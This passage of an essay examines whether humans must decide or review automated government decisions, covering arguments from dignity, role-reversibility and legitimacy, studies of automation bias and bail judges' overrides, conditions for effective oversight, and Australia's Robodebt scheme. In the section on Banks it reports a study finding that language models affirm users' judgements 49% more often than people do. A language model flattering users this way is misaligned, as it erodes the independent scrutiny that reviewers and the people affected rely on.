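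Some people would rather deal with a machine because it has no opinion of them. Gale Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people interviewed by an animated character on a screen were less afraid to disclose personal matters when they believed a computer, rather than a person, was running it. Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenung found in 2023 that unemployed women were more likely to let an algorithm assess their job prospects when the alternative was a man rather than a woman. Neither result shows that people want machines to decide about their benefits, but someone who has to explain a gambling debt, or who expects an official to dislike her accent, might understandably prefer a machine.

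If the office owes respect to the claimant herself, she should be able to refuse the form it takes. Forcing a human reader on someone who doesn't want a stranger to see her medical letters would put a theory of her dignity ahead of her own wishes. So the respect argument supports a right to ask for a person better than it supports a rule that a person must always decide. But the claimant has no real choice if asking for an official means waiting six weeks for an answer the machine would give today. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues distrust consent for this kind of reason, and want some high-stakes automation to remain off limits even when people have nominally agreed to it.

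The respect argument does not justify having an official click "approve" without reading the case. The official has not considered the claimant as a person, but the name on the decision suggests to her that someone has. An office that appeals to dignity must either fund the time an official needs to consider her case or admit that the machine decided it.

### Judges who could be judged

A different argument concerns the judge's position in society. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, set out to defend human judgement without claiming that humans judge better. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

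1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so no one is by nature entitled to sit in judgement on anyone else.
2. Judging is compatible with equality if the roles are reversible, meaning that those who judge are themselves exposed to judgements of the same kind.
3. A judge who is exposed in this way can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". The judgement then becomes part of how a community governs itself.
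4. A machine can't stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
5. So a machine shouldn't judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members return to ordinary life after the verdict and could one day be defendants. They consider this among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

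A lot depends on what "could" means in the second step. If it means the judge has a realistic chance of ending up in the same position, the argument excludes many human judges too. A tenured judge is unlikely ever to be charged with shoplifting, and an immigration officer who is a citizen can't be deported. The argument would then be weakest for asylum seekers, who are among those with the most to fear from a careless decision. If "could" means only that the judge might have been born into the other person's life, every human meets the condition and no machine does. But we learn little from that, because the benefit official still clicks even though he might have been born into a claimant's life.

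The most defensible reading probably lies between these. It requires people who judge others to live under the law they apply, so that a harsh interpretation could in principle fall on them or their families. Jurors meet this standard, and so do most benefit officials, since anyone can lose a job. But the people who write an automatic rule may meet it too. If a legislature approves the rule and its members are subject to it, equals are still governing one another, even though a machine applies the rule.

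In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when humans judge, but argues that it serves further ends that AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be restraint. Human judges who can never suffer under their own rulings may become careless or cruel, so a society has good reason to keep them subject to those rulings. An AI judge has no comfort to protect or cruel impulses to restrain, so it may not need the same check.

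That objection succeeds if reversibility is only a means to an end, which its defenders deny. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call reversibility a duty-based reason that would hold even if machines produced better consequences by every measure. They add a new argument, which they trace through Aristotle and Seneca, that reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

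Software can produce lenient results, so the claim must be that leniency from software isn't mercy. Even if mercy means giving up a claim against someone, whoever shows it doesn't have to own the claim. A judge who is lenient with a thief gives up the state's claim, so a machine isn't ruled out just because it has no claims of its own. The state can also give up its claims by general rule. Legislatures sometimes pass amnesties that free thousands of prisoners whose files nobody has read, and many people would call that merciful. But an amnesty lacks a response to each particular prisoner from someone who can imagine being him, which is a real loss, though a narrower one than losing mercy altogether.

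Mercy presupposes that someone has done wrong or owes something, so the argument from mercy also covers only decisions about punishments, sanctions and debts. A claimant who hid one week's wages to buy her son winter shoes might need mercy, but the claimant whose employer paid her twice in March does not, because she did nothing wrong.

### The right to decide

A retired judge who walked into a courtroom and announced the right sentence would have no authority over the defendant. The philosopher David Estlund argued similarly against government by experts, saying that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. In 2016 John Danaher extended the argument to government by software, which he called "algocracy". He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can understand the process and take part in it. Systems that outperform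 people tend to work in ways that people can neither understand nor take part in, so using them may produce better decisions that are less legitimate. Danaher considered keeping such systems out, which would mean losing their benefits, and adapting them so that people could understand and participate. He doubted that either would work well.

Ordinary citizens already take no part in setting interest rates, and few understand how central banks do it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that this can still be acceptable because a central bank's overseers, though they know less than the bankers, know enough to evaluate the bank's performance for themselves. The paper applies the same idea to criminal courts that use software to assess a defendant's risk. The software can still be called advisory while the gap in ability between it and the judges is modest,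 because the judges can reach their own view. On this account, Danaher's worry becomes serious when nobody can evaluate a system any more, which is far from true of a tool that compares deposits with wages.

Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power must exercise it by legitimate procedures and with proper authority, and that members of their political community must be able to tell that they do. Those in power therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person affected. Even a letter that fully explained the claimant's own case would not be enough if nobody outside the ministry could find out who had set the threshold or which law allowed it. But a ministry could meet these requirements with a fully automatic system if it published the rule, its legal basis and the names of those in charge. Lazar's argument limits who may control such a system and how secretive they can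 be, but it doesn't by itself require a person to take part in each decision.

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *The Non-Delegable Core* that some governing functions must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, whatever AI is capable of. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) develop the argument further in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They say engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs and opening its logic to inspection, but accountability also requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Authority must also run in an unbroken chain from those who decide back to the people they represent. In their view, authorisation is a relationship between humans, so the chain breaks when an algorithm decides.

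The decisions that they think nobody may delegate are those that

- determine fundamental rights,
- exercise coercive power,
- have irreversible consequences, or
- require moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify beforehand.

For these decisions, a human must take part in the deciding itself, not just supervise from a distance or review the results later. Neither the monitored rule nor the human on the loop would meet this requirement. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues deliberately avoid basing their argument on any such defect, so no one can refute it by building better machines.

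They answer three objections. The first is that humans have already decided by writing the system's rules. They reply that these decisions are the ones for which rules written in advance are inadequate. The second is that another AI could supervise the system. They reply that this makes the chain of supervision longer but still doesn't end it with a person. The third, which they find strongest, is that a well-built system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They concede this entirely, but reply that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it.

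The first of these replies supports only part of Engin and colleagues' list. Rules written in advance are inadequate for contextual moral judgement, but a coercive or irreversible decision can still follow from a clear rule. An automatic fine for running a red light is coercive, yet the workshop participants saw no need for a human to be involved. Engin and colleagues leave it to others to draw the boundary in each field, but without a threshold of seriousness, their list would include parking tickets and tax bills.

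Their own account of older government is also in tension with the demand for presence. They say accountability used to rest on a minister who was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority and could lose office over it. That minister never saw most of the cases. If Parliament could hold her to account for a clerk's decision that she knew nothing about, it could presumably do so for a machine's. They can answer that the clerk was a human link in the chain who could also be held responsible. But the fact that the old chain had more people in it doesn't show that legitimacy would fail with fewer.

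They also describe a paradox that threatens their conclusion. As a system gets better, people have less reason and less ability to second-guess it, and deferring to it becomes delegation in practice. They conclude that institutions must keep humans present by design. But if the person present can't judge independently, he is only passing on the system's output, which is what they want to rule out.

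The solution may be to separate finding facts from deciding what to do about them. A judge who accepts a laboratory's DNA match still decides the sentence, and nobody thinks the laboratory has taken over her authority. Likewise, a system might be far more reliable than the official at establishing that the claimant hid a week's wages, but its accuracy doesn't settle whether the state should stop her rent money over it.

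Human review of individual cases can also miss harms that build up across many decisions. Engin and colleagues give the example of online moderation, where no single removed post matters much, but millions of removals can narrow what a democracy is able to discuss. They want such patterns monitored continuously by an institution with the power to correct them.

### The decisions that remain covered

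Respect, reciprocity and authority pick out overlapping sets of decisions. The table shows how each fares once the objections have been taken into account.

| Decision | Respect | Reciprocity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fining a driver from a clear photograph | Weak: no verdict on character | Weak: little to judge and little at stake | Weak if officials answer for the rule and hear appeals |
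| Recalculating a benefit from declared wages | Weak: a sum | Weak: nobody is judged | Weak, for the same reason |
| Diagnosing a stroke | Weak: no verdict on the patient's conduct | Weak: the doctor isn't the patient's judge | Weak: a diagnosis is not an order |
| Stopping a benefit for fraud | Strong: it accuses her of dishonesty | Moderate: a sanction, where mercy may matter | Strong if she could lose her home |
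| Deporting someone | Strong if it turns on whether officials believe them | Weak: a citizen can't be deported | Strong: coercive and hard to reverse |
| Sentencing an offender | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The case for having a human decide is strongest when an authority blames or coerces a particular person, the stakes are serious, and the facts leave room for judgment. Many automated decisions do not meet all three conditions, including most routine decisions in a benefit office.

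Dignity and legitimate authority also differ in whether the person affected can waive the protection. A claimant may waive the respect an office owes her, but she can't so easily waive the requirement that whoever decides her case has legitimate authority, because the public also has an interest in who exercises power in its name. For example, an offender's preference for being sentenced by a machine doesn't give the machine the right to sentence him.

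Where the grounds do apply, they have to be weighed against accuracy, because an official may wrongly suspend a claimant whom a machine would have cleared, and she then suffers for other people's principles. An office can reduce this harm considerably. All three grounds concern power used *against* a person, so none gives a claimant reason to object if software drops a suspicion about her without an official's review. The office could therefore let the system clear people by itself but require an official to read the file before suspending anyone. It could even let the system's finding of innocence block a suspension that the official wanted. This works less well in a criminal court, where a victim may feel that acquittal by machine shows her as little respect as conviction by machine would show the accused.

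## Whether human reviewers improve automated decisions

Requiring an official to read the file before anyone loses a benefit protects claimants only if officials can tell an automated tool's mistakes from its correct decisions. Researchers have tested how well people do this in laboratories, courts and a child protection office. Most people do it badly, but comparing them with the few who do it well suggests what an office would have to change.

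### When review reduces errors

The test for whether reviewing fraud flags reduces errors applies to any yes-or-no decision. If software gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of these errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, review helps only if

$$e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot f$$

A human reviewer can correct most of the software's mistakes and still increase the total number of errors by overturning correct decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit applications and gets 5% wrong, making 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 30. If he also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, he adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. If he overturns only 2%, he adds 19, and the total falls to 39. The break-even rate is just under 3.2%, which is low because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one.

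Review helps only if the reviewer is right more than half the time when he overrules the software. He is right in 30 of the 68 cases where he overrules it at 4%, and in 30 of 49 at 2%. An office could estimate how often its reviewers are right when they overrule the software by investigating a random sample of the decisions they changed.

Wrongful refusals usually do more harm than wrongful grants, but whether this favours human review depends on which decisions the reviewer sees. Suppose the software refuses 225 of the 1,000 applications and grants 775, with 25 errors in each group. In the last column, a wrongful refusal is treated as ten times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

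| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 25 | 25 | 50 | 275 |
| Review of every decision, *f* = 4% | 40 | 18 | 58 | 418 |
| Review of every decision, *f* = 2% | 25 | 14 | 39 | 264 |
| Review of refusals only, *f* = 4% | 10 | 33 | 43 | 133 |

The reviewer who overturns 4% does a lot of harm when he checks every decision, mainly by refusing 30 people whom the software had rightly accepted. Checking only refusals prevents that mistake and halves the harm. Even the more careful reviewer doesn't reduce the number of people wrongly refused if he checks every decision, because he reverses 15 wrong refusals and wrongly refuses 15 other people.

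Weighting the errors can also make a reviewer look more skilled than he is. If he decided whether to overturn each refusal by tossing a coin, the harm would still fall from 275 to about 250, because with these weights the software refuses people too readily and any leniency helps. The office could get the same benefit by changing the software's threshold. To find out whether the reviewer has any skill, it has to compare him with software that is equally lenient.

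### How well people spot a machine's mistakes

Lawmakers have rarely asked for such comparisons. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test beforehand whether people can oversee the system.

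Green thinks this leads to circular reasoning, as in a 2016 case where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the scores, and upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But risk scores can't improve sentencing unless they change some sentences.

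Green had already run experiments on the question with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen 2019), 554 people recruited online read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants and earned more for accurate estimates. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score, but their estimates were still less accurate than the score itself. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

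When the score was higher than participants would otherwise have guessed, it also raised their estimates 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises a second set of experiments, which added loan applications and tried six ways of presenting the score. Seeing the score made people more accurate in almost every case, but in all but one they relied on it just as much when it performed badly as when it performed well.

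These participants weren't judges, and the design gave them little chance to beat the score. The profiles contained the five facts used to calculate the score, plus race and gender, so participants could hardly discover relevant information missing from the score, whereas judges in real courts often can.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again and recommended release or detention, and the judge then decided. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

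A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more misconduct, even if she chooses them well. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random. The people a strict judge detained therefore resembled some whom a lenient judge released, and the researchers could use the lenient judge's results to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

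On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well if they had chosen their overrides at random. Most of the judges weren't trading public safety for defendants' liberty, because the comparison holds the number of releases fixed. Each additional person who misbehaved after release took the place of someone who stayed in jail and would not have misbehaved.

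The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, but fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more of the low-risk defendants who came before them next.

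*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, notes that the sample was small. It included 62 judges, so the successful tenth amounts to about six people. That is enough to show that skilled overriding is possible, but not to show other courts how to recognise who has the skill.

Other field studies are less discouraging. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believed was the first randomised trial of risk scores with judges deciding real cases. The same research group later analysed bail decisions from that trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. They found that the scores hadn't made the judges more accurate, but that the tool would have done worse than the judges if it had decided alone. Whether reviewers help therefore depends on the tool as well as the people.

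Reviewers also did fairly well in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection hotline staff see a risk score and decide which families to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Green, who is generally sceptical of oversight, accepts that staff caught many of the errors. Other evidence about the family, such as the caller's account, probably helped them.

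Reviewers may also depart from a tool's recommendations for moral reasons. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk scores, cites two earlier findings. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from it and prevented part of the increase. Young people reoffend more, so the Virginia judges' sentences may have matched the risk of reoffending less closely but been fairer. An evaluation based only on reoffending would count this as a failure of oversight.

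The broadest evidence comes from laboratory studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, a standardised unit in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. For decisions with a fixed set of options, that shortfall was 0.27.

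The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI beat people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment in the collection found both patterns with the same set-up and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
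| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Most offices, however, buy a tool because it outperforms their staff and then ask those staff to check it, so the reviewers may not know when to overrule it. Green and Chen call this an "empty cycle of oversight". As tools improve, more offices will be in this position.

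The comparison with people working alone still matters. If the law requires an official to decide, giving him a good tool will probably reduce errors, even though letting the tool decide alone might reduce them further. Most of the research concerns simplified tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that studies of oversight are either conceptual or built around artificial checking exercises, so researchers know little about how people oversee systems at work.

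### Why reviewers fail

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a flight-simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who received a false engine fire warning shut the engine down, although the pilots had said in interviews that they wouldn't do so because of such a warning alone. Similarly, a benefit official may believe that he checks every flag but still act on one without other evidence.

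Reviewers leave some errors uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Many offices create the same imbalance with software that lets officials approve a decision with one click but requires a written reason, or a supervisor's consent, to overrule it. This may prevent some careless overrides, but it also prevents good ones. Offices could instead require a short reason for either choice.

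A heavy workload makes this problem worse. An official with a hundred files and an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Spatola argues that deferring to a tool under time pressure makes sense for officials if managers reward speed and the tool has usually helped. He adds that explanations help only if people have a reason to examine them and find examining them easier than doing the task themselves. His finding that reliance makes people less vigilant agrees in direction with the annotation experiment, but his commentary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how quickly vigilance declines.

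Errors are also rare when the tool is good. If 1 flag in 100 is wrong, an official who approves everything is right 99 times, and his daily work doesn't teach him to look for the exception. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require worse AI. A benefit office could hardly give officials a worse tool on purpose, since the added errors would harm innocent claimants. But it could mix invented files with known errors into the queue, much as airports project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. This would keep officials alert and let the office measure how many errors they catch.

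Skills fade without practice, which also worries doctors. People who approve a machine's decisions all day get little practice at making their own. Checking can also be harder than deciding, because reviewers have to work out where a system that usually outperforms them has gone wrong. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then leave the same people to supervise the result, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

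Some reviewers have no real authority to disagree. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one. An official whose supervisor reverses his overrides may likewise stop trying to understand the cases.

Even an official with full authority may find it safer to agree with the tool. The economist Albright studied bail decisions, some made with an algorithmic recommendation and some without. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%, apparently because judges expected less blame if a defendant they released went on to offend. Similarly, an official who approves a wrong fraud flag can blame the tool, but has no such excuse after clearing a flagged claimant who turns out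 to be a fraudster. An office could use this effect to protect claimants by having the tool recommend continued payment whenever the evidence is weak.

People don't always defer, though. The bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of the judges did so badly. The difficulty is knowing when to disagree. If a manager tells officials to trust the tool less, they will probably catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. The British data protection regulator and its European counterparts have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system. Green objects to treating frequent overrides as a sign of quality. Officials who learn that their employer wants some disagreement can easily supply it, and if the tool is good, most of their overrides will be wrong.

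### What would make review work

Explanations and training are the usual remedies, and neither has a strong record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations or confidence levels did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Asking people to record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer looks more promising, because they can then compare the two.

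Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override that leaves the claimant's payment suspended.
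- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The benefit official needs the payslips, but also needs to know that the tool misreads irregular paydays.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind may wander. A hundred-file queue can have a similar effect.
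- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to prevent the harm. An official who mainly wants to empty his queue may satisfy the other three conditions and still approve everything.

On their account, the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible. A post that meets them therefore gives the official a fair chance of doing the job and makes it fairer to blame him when he doesn't.

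The conditions can be hard to verify in advance. Most of the bail judges had legal power to decide, more information than the algorithm, and presumably a wish to decide well, yet their overrides did harm. Sterz and colleagues could reply that these judges lacked epistemic access, because they didn't know which facts predicted misconduct. That seems right, but the judges probably couldn't have identified this problem, and the researchers discovered it only by comparing results. The four conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failing arrangement than for proving that a new one will work.

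They do suggest changes to the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects them with research on what makes work satisfying. Overseers who can master the task and see that their contribution matters should be more attentive and more likely to have the right intentions. For the benefit official, this could mean handling fewer files, learning what happened to the claimants he cleared, and deciding some cases without the tool.

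Sterz and colleagues also describe a way to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the proposed set. The method is less helpful against a mistaken wage payment, because a tool trained without such cases may propose a single wrong answer, and the case would then never reach the reviewer.

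Green puts the burden on the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a written justification and get the approval of the public or a democratically accountable body. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however good the oversight. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

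| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide without it |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely alone | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

If people would be working with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the two together, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring them in use. One of Green's models for public approval is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

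This is a much better basis for a claim of human control than an official's signature. It would also make it harder for managers to blame the person who clicked, since they would have vouched for the evidence themselves. But short experiments won't reveal the habits reviewers form over months of correct flags, so the trial should run for a realistic period and workload, as Spatola also recommends. Green's scheme also requires algorithms to pass a test that officials working alone never had to pass. If unaided officials wrongly suspend more claimants than a tool would, each month spent delaying the tool harms claimants. A fairer trial would compare officials alone, the tool alone and the two together.

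Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, says this kind of debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. Drawing on sociological research, Banks argues that professionals develop expertise by dealing with other people, so oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with their colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected. An official who mentions an odd file to a colleague may learn that a local employer pays late. A tool that displays a precise risk score can make such conversations seem unnecessary. Language models may weaken these exchanges further, because they affirm users' judgements 49% more often than people do, according to a study Banks cites.

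Developers need contact with reviewers too. If the official can tell them that forty flags came from one employer, they can correct the tool for everyone, which overriding individual decisions would not do, however many were overridden. A claimant who can reach the official is the most likely source of a fact that both the official and the tool lack.

Banks's proposal is an untested theory, and adding colleagues doesn't seem to be enough. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed about as many automation failures as people working alone. The second person presumably helps only if they have different information or a reason to question the first. For example, one official could speak to the claimant while another reads the records.

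### The grounds that remain

If an office tries all this and its reviewers still don't reduce serious errors, it loses its instrumental reason to have them review every case. The experiments provide little evidence for or against the other reasons. For example, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions the view that human decisions are morally better or more legitimate.

The justifications based on respect, legitimate authority and the version of individual justice that requires a person to consider the claimant therefore still hold. The one based on accountability does too, though a named official who answers for the tool can often provide accountability without anyone reviewing each case.

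The right to contest a decision is easier to defend than routine review, because there is still some reason to think it improves decisions. Most of the experiments test whether a reviewer can improve on a machine by looking at much the same information. A claimant who objects can bring new evidence, such as a payslip, that neither the reviewer nor the machine had. Poor results from routine review are therefore no reason to abolish appeals, and may be a reason to move staff from routine review to appeals.

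Human review justified on the remaining grounds can still add errors, and an office can use the error condition to estimate how many. In the example of 1,000 applications, the less careful reviewer adds 15 wrongful refusals if he checks every decision. If he checks only refusals, everyone the office turns down still gets a human decision, and he prevents 15 wrongful refusals but adds 8 wrongful grants. So someone who values human decisions for reasons other than accuracy should still care which decisions people review.

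Even then, automation bias, a long queue or a supervisor who punishes disagreement can keep an official from really considering a case. That lets errors through and also defeats these grounds for human control.

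## Public services

A bank that rejects people because of a bad model will lose some of them to other banks, but a benefit office won't lose claimants this way, because they have no other state to claim from. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* points out that citizens can't choose another provider and that a public body can't choose whom it serves. The state can also enforce its decisions, by taking money out of someone's wages or deporting them. Its officials may act only where the law gives them power, so an official needs legal authority to stop a payment, whereas a shop can turn a customer away for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

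The need for legal authority can be an argument for human control. Statutes usually give a power to an office-holder, and courts have had to decide whether a computer's output counts as that person's decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum, which he did. The Federal Court held, by a majority, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because no person had gone through the mental process of deciding. But a parliament can remove this obstacle with a short provision, as Australia's had already done for social security by letting officials arrange for computers to make decisions.

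Some legal rules protect discretion more directly. In English law, an official with discretion must not follow a policy so rigidly that they refuse to listen to someone with something new to say. Since 2017, German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the law leaves no discretion or margin of judgement in the matter. Neither rule helps much if the official who formally holds the discretion no longer uses it.

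### From the front line to the system

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described how teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public use discretion. He argued that their daily decisions effectively become public policy, because most people encounter the law only through these officials. They always have more cases than time, so they develop shortcuts, such as making people wait, concentrating on cases that are likely to succeed, and sorting clients into types. They can also apply a harsh rule leniently to claimants who seem deserving, or make it hard for those who don't to benefit from a generous rule.

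Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed this discretion, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides each case from a paper file. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters facts into a program that structures the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the case from start to finish, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer the public's questions. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, and the system finds the owner and sends the fine.

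Somebody still has to decide what the law means. A designer programming "monthly income" must choose between money earned in a month and money received in it, and that choice then applies to every claimant. Bovens and Zouridis worried that the people who convert statutes into code were in effect making law with little supervision. In the benefit office, whoever set the threshold for "probable fraud" has most of the discretion, even though the office looks like a screen-level bureaucracy because an official sits at a screen and clicks. Adding a second official to click after the first wouldn't return any of that discretion to the officials.

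Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that if a public body's contract doesn't specify how its staff will intervene, the supplier decides. Staff may then get controls they can't use because the interface is poor or they don't have time. One sample clause requires that an operator can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. A benefit office can meet that standard without the claimant being any better off.

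A better suggestion is that the buyer should have typical users try a system on realistic scenarios before accepting it. The office could include a missed payday as one scenario and withhold payment from the supplier if officials approved the suspension. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight and reduces each payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office has records of what employers paid each person over the year. The welfare agency had long compared these records with its own figures, and when they didn't match, an officer investigated, often by asking the employer for payroll records. Officers completed about 20,000 cases a year.

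The scheme Australians came to call Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and dropped most of this work. Software sent the person a letter asking her to explain the difference online. The first letters left out the helpline number. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the software divided her annual income by 26 and treated the result as her earnings for every fortnight. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

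Consider someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other six months. To simplify the rules, suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Her apparent debt is

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = \$5{,}850$$

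In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging income isn't always harmful, and the monitored rule used it to protect the part-time worker. But Australian law measured income by the fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

The government had reason to know this. In 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy advised that averaging of this kind didn't comply with the legislation. Members of the appeals tribunal later set aside individual debts for the same reason. The agency didn't appeal against these rulings or change the scheme, which continued until the government conceded a test case in November 2019. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme also distressed the agency's employees, according to research cited in *Exploring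 citizens' stances on AI in public services*.

The old investigations protected people partly because officers obtained the real fortnightly figures and partly because the work was slow, which limited how many people one bad rule could hurt. When claimants lost these investigations, they also lost the principle that the state must prove a debt before collecting it. Having a person approve each debt would have restored that principle only if the reviewers had been required to find out what each person earned in each fortnight. An officer who simply divided a year's income by 26 and signed the result would have raised the same unlawful debt.

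Robodebt also shows a limit of appeals. People who reached the tribunal could win, but the government still applied the same calculation to thousands of others. Appeals protect people who don't appeal only if someone has a duty to stop using a rule that tribunals repeatedly reject.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

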